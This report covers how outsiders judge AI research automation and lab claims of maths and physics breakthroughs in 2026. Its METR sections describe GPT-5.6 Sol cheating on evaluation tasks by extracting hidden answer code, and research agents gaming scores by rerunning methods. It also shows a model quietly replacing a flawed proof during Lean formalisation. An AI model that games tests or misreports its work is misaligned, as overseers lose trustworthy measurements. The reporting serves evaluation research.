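Laboratories gain from a high automation figure when they want to impress customers and from a low one when they want to avoid new safety duties. METR's review shows how a low figure could arise without anyone lying. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top scores on most of the company's autonomy tests. To judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

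The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months and with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%.

Anthropic told employees in the survey's title and introduction that it would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level in its safety policy. One heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

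Five employees initially chose an answer higher than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even if every conversation is fair, following up only the high answers can bias a survey. If six people misread the question, and three answer too high and three too low, only the high answers get corrected.

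METR also cited its developer trial as a reason to doubt that employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their work. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this mainly on its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a field of research during months of public use. It thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't.

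Neither incentive means that a particular number is wrong. Anthropic could benefit from reporting that Claude leads a quarter of its research, and also from reporting that progress hasn't doubled, but both claims could still be accurate.

### Research without the laboratory's help

Tests outside the laboratories can show whether agents can do the kind of work that would speed up research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduced "shadow evaluations", in which an agent takes on the central question of a good but unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

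Kirgis and colleagues tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

Two papers are a small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. But the result fits OpenAI's figures, in which agents do a great deal of coding and very little high-level planning. It also shows how agents could write most of a laboratory's code while people still do the thinking that limits its progress.

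METR's time horizon is a more common outside measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve. If a task takes a person time *t*, the estimated chance of success is:

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is 50%, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A strong model succeeds at nearly all the short tasks, so the few longest ones largely determine its *h*.

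That made GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
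| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under the usual scoring rule. If cheating counted as success, the model could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. Counting cheating as failure could underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the same tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, and excluding the attempts where it cheated removes some of the most informative long tasks.

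METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other scores OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and didn't change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

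### Automated alignment researchers

A laboratory can also give agents a research problem with a clear score and compare their results with people's. Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner did this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, such as deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

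For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They searched the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, saw its score and tried again. A separate program scored the trained models, so the agents never saw the test questions.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

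(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a model from 60% to 80%, for instance, closes half of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. Because this mean multiplies the results together before taking a root, a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%.

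The best methods improved all ten behaviours, and the top-scoring method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up in open-ended conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents found real improvements, but the evidence that the models kept their other abilities is weaker. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten behaviours, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the capability check because the test was too small to distinguish such drops from chance.

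The comparison with people is also less impressive than it sounds. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours to propose ideas for the same benchmarks. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, and the people closed 20%.

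But the researchers never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. An idea can score zero because just one benchmark didn't improve, and a second attempt might fix that. The agents had roughly 150 attempts per behaviour, and the reported method was the best of them. If all 150 had been equally good, and chance moved each score by about three points, the best would have looked about eight points better than it was. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both problems and say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

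A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the methods reported as best came from cheating. The monitor used the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots, and the true rate could be higher.

The hardest problems in alignment have no reliable score. For example, nobody has a benchmark for whether a model is hiding something from supervisors less capable than it is. Chen, Wen and Kirchner limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. One of their experiments supports this limit, because the improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several.

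Researchers could test whether the result carries over by choosing a problem with a trustworthy score and hiding that score until the agents had finished. The agents would have to design their own experiments and decide which method to trust, as researchers must when no benchmark exists. People would work on the same problem with the same computing budget and freedom to revise their ideas. The study partly did this by using a hidden benchmark, but the agents still had several closely related scores to guide them at every step.

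In another test, organisers would plant a flaw in a model and ask agents to find and fix it without telling them what it was. Knowing the answer, the organisers could count missed flaws and false alarms. Success would be more convincing if the agents also did well in shadow evaluations of unpublished alignment papers, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises in training.

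## Laboratories' discovery announcements, August to December 2026

Outsiders can read a proof once a laboratory publishes it, unlike the internal messages behind an automation index. Between August and December 2026, OpenAI announced five sets of results in mathematics and physics, and Anthropic announced a discovery in biology. The table lists separately what OpenAI announced, what it released, and what other people had checked by early December.

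| Date and subject | Announced | Released | Checked by others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 August: ten problems | Solutions or substantial progress | A paper, Lean proofs and the model's account of its thinking | Specialists found uncredited earlier ideas in two of the results |
| 8 September: Navier–Stokes | A fluid under a smooth force can develop a singularity | A paper and a Lean proof | A team under Anders Hansen found that the two proofs differ |
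| 6 October: 372 problems | Solutions or partial progress | 722 manuscripts, with Lean proofs of about 42% of the main results | Three papers withdrawn and 14 repaired within four days |
| 26 October: Yang–Mills | Existence proofs for several physical theories | Nothing at first; Lean code and a manuscript in November | Five physicists compared the Lean code with the pure Yang–Mills problem |
| 4 December: four-dimensional Poincaré | Infinitely many exotic spheres | Six papers, and a Lean proof that one such sphere exists | A separate build accepted the Lean proof; specialists had just started on the papers |

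### Ten results and an unknown number of failures

On 1 August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, its forthcoming model, had solved or made substantial progress on ten open problems. One was about how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space. Another was whether every group (a structure mathematicians use to describe symmetry) is "sofic", meaning roughly that simpler groups can approximate it. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and it then translated each one into Lean. OpenAI released the write-ups, the Lean translations and the model's narration of its thinking, and took responsibility for the results' correctness.

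OpenAI gave a figure of roughly $2,000 for the computing that found the solutions. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports this as the total for all ten. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote on the day of the announcement that it was the limit for each problem, which would allow a total of about $20,000. Neither version includes spending on problems the model failed to solve. Willison thought the release fairly transparent, but he noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many of these there were. For example, if each of the ten solutions cost $200 and the model also failed on 490 problems at the same cost each, OpenAI would have spent $10,000 per solution.

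OpenAI also overstated the lack of earlier progress on the problems. It first said that they had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, found with colleagues that the key step in the result on sofic groups combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper of his, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. OpenAI then changed the announcement to describe the problems as "long-standing".

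Miller told Scientific American that the pattern looked systematic and pointed to research misconduct. Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper, but that the company had ignored these efforts in its publicity. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. Lean can't help with complaints about attribution, because it checks only whether each step is valid.

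### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The Next Web reported that OpenAI described its next result to reporters on a call before publishing the proof. The outlet later wrote, in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, that the published material narrowed the claim, which it did through the word "force".

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity *u* changes over time:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0

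Here *p* is the pressure, *ν* the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* any outside force. The condition on the right means that the fluid can't be compressed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always keeps moving smoothly, either in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). In statements C and D, the motion breaks down for some smooth starting motion and some smooth force.

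OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D of the official problem. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. Within a finite time, the speed of a shrinking, lengthening vortex grows without limit while its total energy stays finite. This is a solution to the problem as officially stated, but it doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without an external force, because statement A, that an unforced fluid stays smooth, could be true even if C is.

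Finding a flow that breaks down is easy if the force can be anything. One can choose any flow, work out the other terms of the equation, and define the force as whatever is left over. Normally that force would blow up along with the flow. OpenAI's model had to find a vortex whose terms in the equation grow without limit but cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

OpenAI said that on 1 September it set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, using a model still in training. Different groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. About 100 agents then solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, so staff moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass useful ideas between groups.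 According to OpenAI, the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean proof.

The agents found the argument, but people directed them and decided when to share ideas between groups. The account also gives a rough measure of the total effort, which the August announcement did not. OpenAI used about 130 billion of its 300 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) on Navier–Stokes and the rest on the other problems.

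Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

### Disputes over credit

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's search was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had been using language models, including OpenAI's, on closely related problems, and had shown that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning that the pair had been using a particular method on a related problem.

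OpenAI agrees that a rumour started its effort, but says it realised only later whom the rumour was about. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, or that anyone accessed particular users' data to solve the problem. It couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It acknowledged that the pair's result on the forced Euler problem came first, and pointed out that its own Euler result involves no outside force. Buckmaster has said he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the pair's data.

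The difference between the proofs is limited evidence for OpenAI, because a model could learn a promising approach from someone's drafts and still write a different proof. Records of the prompts and the training data would be more useful. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the underlying question as whether researchers can safely use laboratories' tools for unpublished work.

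The race also affected the quality of published work. Buckmaster apologised for the state of the pair's own papers, saying that outside pressure had kept them from spending weeks making the machine-written proofs readable. In a comment that Willison reproduced, Terence Tao warned that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to finish a problem before the original project is done. He added that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas in response.

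On 23 September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be accurate, since "helped discover" leaves Claude's contribution unspecified. Dated transcripts could show which ideas came from the group and which came from Claude.

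### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

The Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not follow the proof in OpenAI's paper, as Hansen's team showed in October. This can happen without anyone intending it, because of how AI systems translate proofs:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean, correctly.
2. The AI reads the paper's proof and uses it as a guide for a Lean proof.
3. Lean rejects the attempt.
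4. The AI revises it, either by fixing the error or by switching to another argument.
5. The AI repeats this until Lean accepts a proof, and then stops.

This process does not require the accepted proof to resemble the paper's. If the paper's proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* demonstrates this with a school-level example. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Hansen's team gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When the team asked the model to write the false argument in Lean, it found the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

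In the Navier–Stokes paper, one of the mismatches is in a lemma about undoing a derivative. The lemma takes a function *F* on a two-dimensional torus (a square with its opposite edges joined) and asks for the function whose derivative in a certain direction is *F*. The proof breaks *F* into waves, each with a frequency *k*, and has to show that the waves of the answer add up to something finite, even after *m* further derivatives. Apart from constants, three things determine their size:

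- Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of 1 + |*k*|.
- Taking *m* derivatives can enlarge it by (1 + |*k*|)*ᵐ*.
- If *F* has *m* + 4 well-behaved derivatives, its own waves shrink at least as fast as 1/(1 + |*k*|)*ᵐ*⁺⁴.

Adding the exponents gives 1 + *m* − (*m* + 4) = −3, so the waves of the answer shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)³. That is fast enough in two dimensions, because the number of waves with frequency near *r* grows only in proportion to *r*, and the sum of *r*/*r*³ = 1/*r*² is finite. The Lean version assumes *m* + 5 well-behaved derivatives and gets an exponent of −4. This lemma is weaker because it assumes more about *F* to reach the same conclusion.

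The Lean code doesn't verify the lemma printed in the paper, though this mismatch looks harmless. The paper's count also works, and *F* is smooth, so it has as many derivatives as either proof needs.

The team's other example, the pressure estimate, differs more between the paper and the Lean version. The paper's bound depends on the size of a velocity. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that velocity varies from place to place, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

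Hansen's team used GPT-6 Astra to look for mismatches, then compared the paper and code by hand. The team wrote in its prompts that it was already concerned about a particular step, which might have encouraged the model to find fault, but readers can check both examples in the public files. The team does not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. After a preliminary look, it also predicts substantial mismatches in OpenAI's Euler proof.

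OpenAI told the Hindustan Times that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. According to its repository, the code formalises the "results" of the two papers. That wording is consistent with a different proof of the final theorem, but not with different versions of the lemmas. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't settle the matter, because someone would still have to check the translation and compare it with the paper. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said that the laboratories are doing only one part of the job.

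### The 722 manuscripts

In September, OpenAI also said that its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, without naming them or publishing proofs. Several weeks later, on 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. They included a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to 1/2.

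This time OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had posed to the model. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it posed about 4,000 and published the results it considered significant. The 372 problems are about 9% of that total. The claimed full solutions make up about 6%, and results with a complete Lean proof make up about 4%. None of these percentages is quite a success rate, because OpenAI may have left out correct solutions that it thought too minor to publish.

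Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that its model failed to solve. That list would show whether the model succeeded across mathematics or mainly in a few fields, and would save other people from paying to repeat the failed attempts. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model made up some of the questions itself, because they are very specific or go against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't reply when Scientific American asked about this. It matters how many of the 372 questions were new, because a question that nobody had asked before is open only in a technical sense.

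### One sign error, three withdrawals

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on.

An invented example shows how such an error spreads. Suppose a paper calculates that two quantities, 3 and −3, add up to zero, and uses this to build an object with a special property. If the second quantity is really +3, the sum is 6 and the object doesn't have the property. Two later papers prove theorems that assume it does. Their own steps may all be correct, but the theorems don't apply to the object the first paper built.

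Papers that rely on the same argument tend to fail together. If three papers each had an independent 5% chance of a fatal error, all three would fail about once in 8,000 times. If they all rest on one argument with a 5% chance of being wrong, all three fail once in 20 times. When a model writes hundreds of papers that build on each other, reviewers can therefore save a lot of work by starting with the papers that support the most others.

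By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Some of the flaws had invalidated the papers' conclusions, according to Infobae. These counts are a poor guide to how many errors remain, because nobody knows how many manuscripts people had read carefully by then. The 17 problems would be about a third of the manuscripts read if that number were 50, but only about 3% if it were 500.

OpenAI added two manuscripts to the repository on 26 October, and by December the repository's numbered groups of results had reached at least 381.

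### Reactions to the October release

OpenAI calls the manuscripts "raw research data", not polished papers, and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. It published everything under an open licence, so anyone can correct or build on the work, and recorded the withdrawals in a public history file. The correction took a day, compared with more than two years for A-Lab's.

Many mathematicians were impressed. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the zeta function result would instantly win a Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Michael Douglas of Harvard University thought the release marked a new era and mattered more than the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI later chose him for the committee that reviewed its Yang–Mills proof. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University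 of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but also expects errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without a Lean version, which are the majority.

Other reactions were harsher. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The Association for Human Mathematics described the release of so many files at once as a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

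These views are compatible, since a proof can be both correct and nearly unreadable. Calling the manuscripts raw data honestly describes their quality, but it leaves other people to read them. The label also fits poorly with headlines about hundreds of solved problems, because researchers normally analyze raw data before claiming results.

OpenAI could also have released the proofs in stages, starting with those that had Lean versions, but that would have kept the rest from specialists, who found the sign error within a day. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI didn't name the model or publish the prompts, so nobody else can repeat the search.

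### Yang–Mills behind closed doors

Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes three ways OpenAI tried releasing results on 26 October. OpenAI simply published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about how waves concentrate, which would also settle the Kakeya conjecture. It also published its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and recruited a group to explain it, including the scientists who had proposed the hypothesis. It gave the physics results only to a committee.

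According to *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи*, a Bulgarian news report from Dir.bg, the model produced the two published proofs on 16 and 18 October and a Lean version of each a day later. The announcement came within ten days, so the outside reviewers started their work in public.

Yang–Mills theory underlies the physics of subatomic particles. The Clay Institute's problem is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and has a "mass gap", meaning that none of its particles are massless. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence. It also claimed existence proofs for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds protons and neutrons together, and for "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics".

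In an announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI says that the model produced the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September and that the Lean version was complete on 16 October. OpenAI therefore waited for a formal check before announcing this result, but it published neither version on 26 October. The committee, led by the physicist David Gross, wanted to be convinced the manuscript was correct before releasing it, while AGMAI called for immediate release.

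The claim was already in the news, so keeping the unchecked proof private could no longer stop it from spreading if it was false. The secrecy mainly prevented critics from testing the claim.

On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied with the proof of pure Yang–Mills existence and published the Lean code, which is about a million lines long. It had checked that the code corresponded to the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Nobody had yet confirmed such a match for the October manuscripts. The committee said it did "not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Its check left open whether the manuscript's argument was correct, as in the Navier–Stokes case.

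Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that OpenAI's proof doesn't solve even half of the official problem. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote in the problem's description that "weak-existence (compactness)" does not count as a solution to the existence part unless other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. Woit says that OpenAI proved this weak kind of existence and nothing comparable to a mass gap.

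A compactness argument proves that a limit exists without showing that there is only one or what it is like. For example, the numbers 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on never settle on one value, but because they stay within bounds, some selection of them must. Taking every other number gives a sequence that settles at 1, or at −1 if one starts a place later. In the physics problem, the sequence consists of approximate versions of Yang–Mills theory, usually on finer and finer grids. A compactness argument shows that some selection of them approaches a limit, but mathematicians would still have to show that the limit behaves as the theory should.

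Woit is right that the official description does not accept this kind of proof by itself. OpenAI's announcement had called pure Yang–Mills existence "part of" the prize problem, which readers would naturally take to mean that the model had solved that part. The committee's judgment still carries weight, especially since Jaffe is a member and helped write the exclusion. To answer Woit, the committee would have to cite the properties of the limit that the Lean code establishes.

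Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", but he expects it to change little for working physicists. He thinks that a proof of the mass gap, which the prize requires, is probably far off. He also said that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s.

The claim about the Standard Model looks weaker. Woit guessed that the "completion" might be a theory called SU(5) without a Higgs field, the field that gives many particles their mass. After criticism of the secrecy, the committee released the full manuscript later in November, which confirmed his guess. Without a Higgs field, the theory can't reproduce the particle masses that the Standard Model describes. The committee published assessments of this result and the one on quantum chromodynamics at the same time, but Woit considers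 them highly incomplete.

Woit also noticed that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable explanations. If those explanations are any good, there was little reason to hold back the manuscript once the code was public.

### Exotic spheres

On 4 December, OpenAI posted six papers that claim to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that if a smooth four-dimensional space can be stretched or bent into a sphere without tearing or gluing, then this can also be done smoothly in both directions, without creases. A counterexample is called an exotic sphere.

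The papers run to about 465 pages and use two approaches, one from knot theory and one from the mathematics of particle physics, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. The papers claim that there are infinitely many exotic spheres and give several results about their structure. The Lean proof covers only the central claim, that the conjecture is false. One exotic sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture, but proving that there are infinitely many also requires showing that they differ from each other.

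OpenAI stated from the start that its Lean proof takes a different route from the accompanying papers. It also disclosed that it hadn't run the Lean and Comparator checks when it added the files to the repository. Readers of the Navier–Stokes paper learned that its Lean proof took a different route only from Hansen's team, a month after the announcement.

By the next day, Lean had accepted the central theorem in a separate build, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) records that its auditors had saved a copy of the release and scanned the files, but had not yet compiled the proof or examined the papers. It also notes that OpenAI's files listed the review status as "unchecked".

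Paul Wedrich of the University of Hamburg told *Nature* that specialists had only begun to study the details, according to UA.News' *OpenAI заявила про спростування гладкої гіпотези Пуанкаре*. If the build report is right and the Lean statement matches the conjecture, the conjecture is false. The claim that infinitely many exotic spheres exist still depended on papers that nobody outside OpenAI had verified.

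## Release rules and records that follow claims over time, 2026

OpenAI's announcements in August and September 2026 led mathematicians to propose rules for releasing machine-written results. Such rules can make a claim easier to check when it appears, but someone also has to keep a record of claims for months or years to find out how many hold up.

### The medallists' letter

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a joint letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that mathematicians solve famous problems mainly to understand the subject better, while AI companies use the solutions as a benchmark. A solution used to be a good sign of new understanding because finding one usually took new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching.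 It is a less reliable sign when a machine can produce the solution directly.

The medallists also objected that companies often announce solutions too quickly to write them up properly, identify the new methods or cite earlier work. They called for urgent action by mathematicians, companies and society, but proposed no specific rules. Tao, who signed the letter and posted it on his blog, regretted that there had been no time for the kind of consultation that preceded the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*.

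Within a week, the letter had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but pointed out that some proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages written over decades. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret machine-written proofs in a similar way. That may well happen, but it doesn't answer the complaint about rushed releases, because the people who wrote the classification could at least explain their own parts of it.

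### An independent advisory group

AGMAI, the advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, began work ten days after the letter. According to its website, OpenAI had approached some of the members about an external advisory board, and they and the company agreed to set up an independent group instead. AGMAI's nine unpaid members include Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' letter, and Tim Gowers, who published his reasons for not signing.

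Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, wrote that nobody outside AGMAI takes part in its discussions, and that its members have signed nothing that limits their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality. He expected AI companies to use the group's statements in their publicity and acknowledged that they could ignore its advice. But he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about how companies release results if they refused to suggest a better way. A commenter, Jerome Buzzi, disagreed and argued that companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had wanted to meet academic standards.

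*OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) reports that the group does not advise OpenAI on how quickly to advance its internal mathematical research. This limit excludes much of what worried the medallists. AGMAI still raised the subject in its recommendations of 29 September, which began by asking laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

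### The recommendations of 29 September

AGMAI received more than 600 replies to a survey and said that "a clear plurality" supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and the people who replied may not be typical of mathematicians.

AGMAI wants a mathematician who fully understands a result to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as is customary. Its new rules are for results that nobody yet understands. Under these rules, the AI laboratory should search the literature and cite related ideas, even if its model found them independently, and have a model write a readable version of each proof. It should then deposit the papers in a repository that no AI laboratory controls, where each paper has a permanent identifier and a record of later changes.

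For each result, the laboratory should disclose the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should provide a formal proof where possible and otherwise state how much it has formalised. For example, a Lean proof might be complete except for some standard theorems assumed without proof.

When a laboratory releases many results at once, AGMAI also wants it to explain how it chose the problems and report how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models failed to solve. Difficulty matters because an overall success rate can mislead. If a model solves 368 of 3,600 fairly obscure problems and four of 400 famous ones, its overall success rate is about 9%, but its success rate on the famous problems is 1%.

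Finally, AGMAI wants laboratories to help pay for the work of understanding their results. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide who gets the money, so that laboratories couldn't choose who does this work.

### What OpenAI published a week later

OpenAI said it drew on this advice when it released its manuscripts on 6 October. The table compares the main requests with the release.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
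| --- | --- |
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | All the manuscripts came from an unreleased model |
| Use a repository that no AI laboratory controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository |
| Record later changes | Corrections appear as new versions, and the old versions stay public |
| Disclose the model's name and the prompts | Neither |
| Summarise the reasoning for each result | Summaries for 10 of 372 groups of results |
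| Give the time and cost for each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing |
| Formalise the proofs or state their status | Lean versions of about 42% of the main results |
| Count the comparable problems that the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems posed |

OpenAI said it was still exploring repositories run by the mathematical community (Business Standard, *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). It also promised money for workshops and conferences on major AI-produced results (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

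The release was more open than OpenAI's August announcement, which gave no count of attempts. But it omitted the prompts, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI made that claim to Scientific American, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In response, Andrew Sutherland of MIT advised treating such claims as unverified until others could use the model and replicate the results.

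The Association for Human Mathematics, a critic of the group's role, had a stronger objection. In The Indian Express's *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*, it accused OpenAI of overlooking AGMAI's central request, to stop this kind of testing. A laboratory can follow most of a list of rules and still reject the most important one. Hairer's prediction about publicity also proved reasonable. Engadget described the breakthroughs as "confirmed" by the advisory group, although AGMAI had given advice on how to release the papers, which is different from checking them. International Business Times Australia reported that the group had not endorsed the findings.

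Dissatisfaction continued after the release. The Hindustan Times reported that mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October felt that laboratories weren't keeping their promises of transparency.

### Credit for explaining a result

According to Harvard CMSA, the 32 mathematicians at Harvard's October summit thought mathematics must stop placing primary value on being first to prove a result, especially when an AI tool can supply the argument with little effort. They wanted hiring committees to credit formalisation, maintaining shared projects and turning verified machine proofs into readable mathematics. They also suggested that departments might consider research statements without future plans, since nobody knows which problems will still be open.

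These changes would weaken one cause of early claims, because a researcher who can get credit for explaining a theorem later has less reason to announce a doubtful proof now. But university hiring committees have little influence over companies that want publicity.

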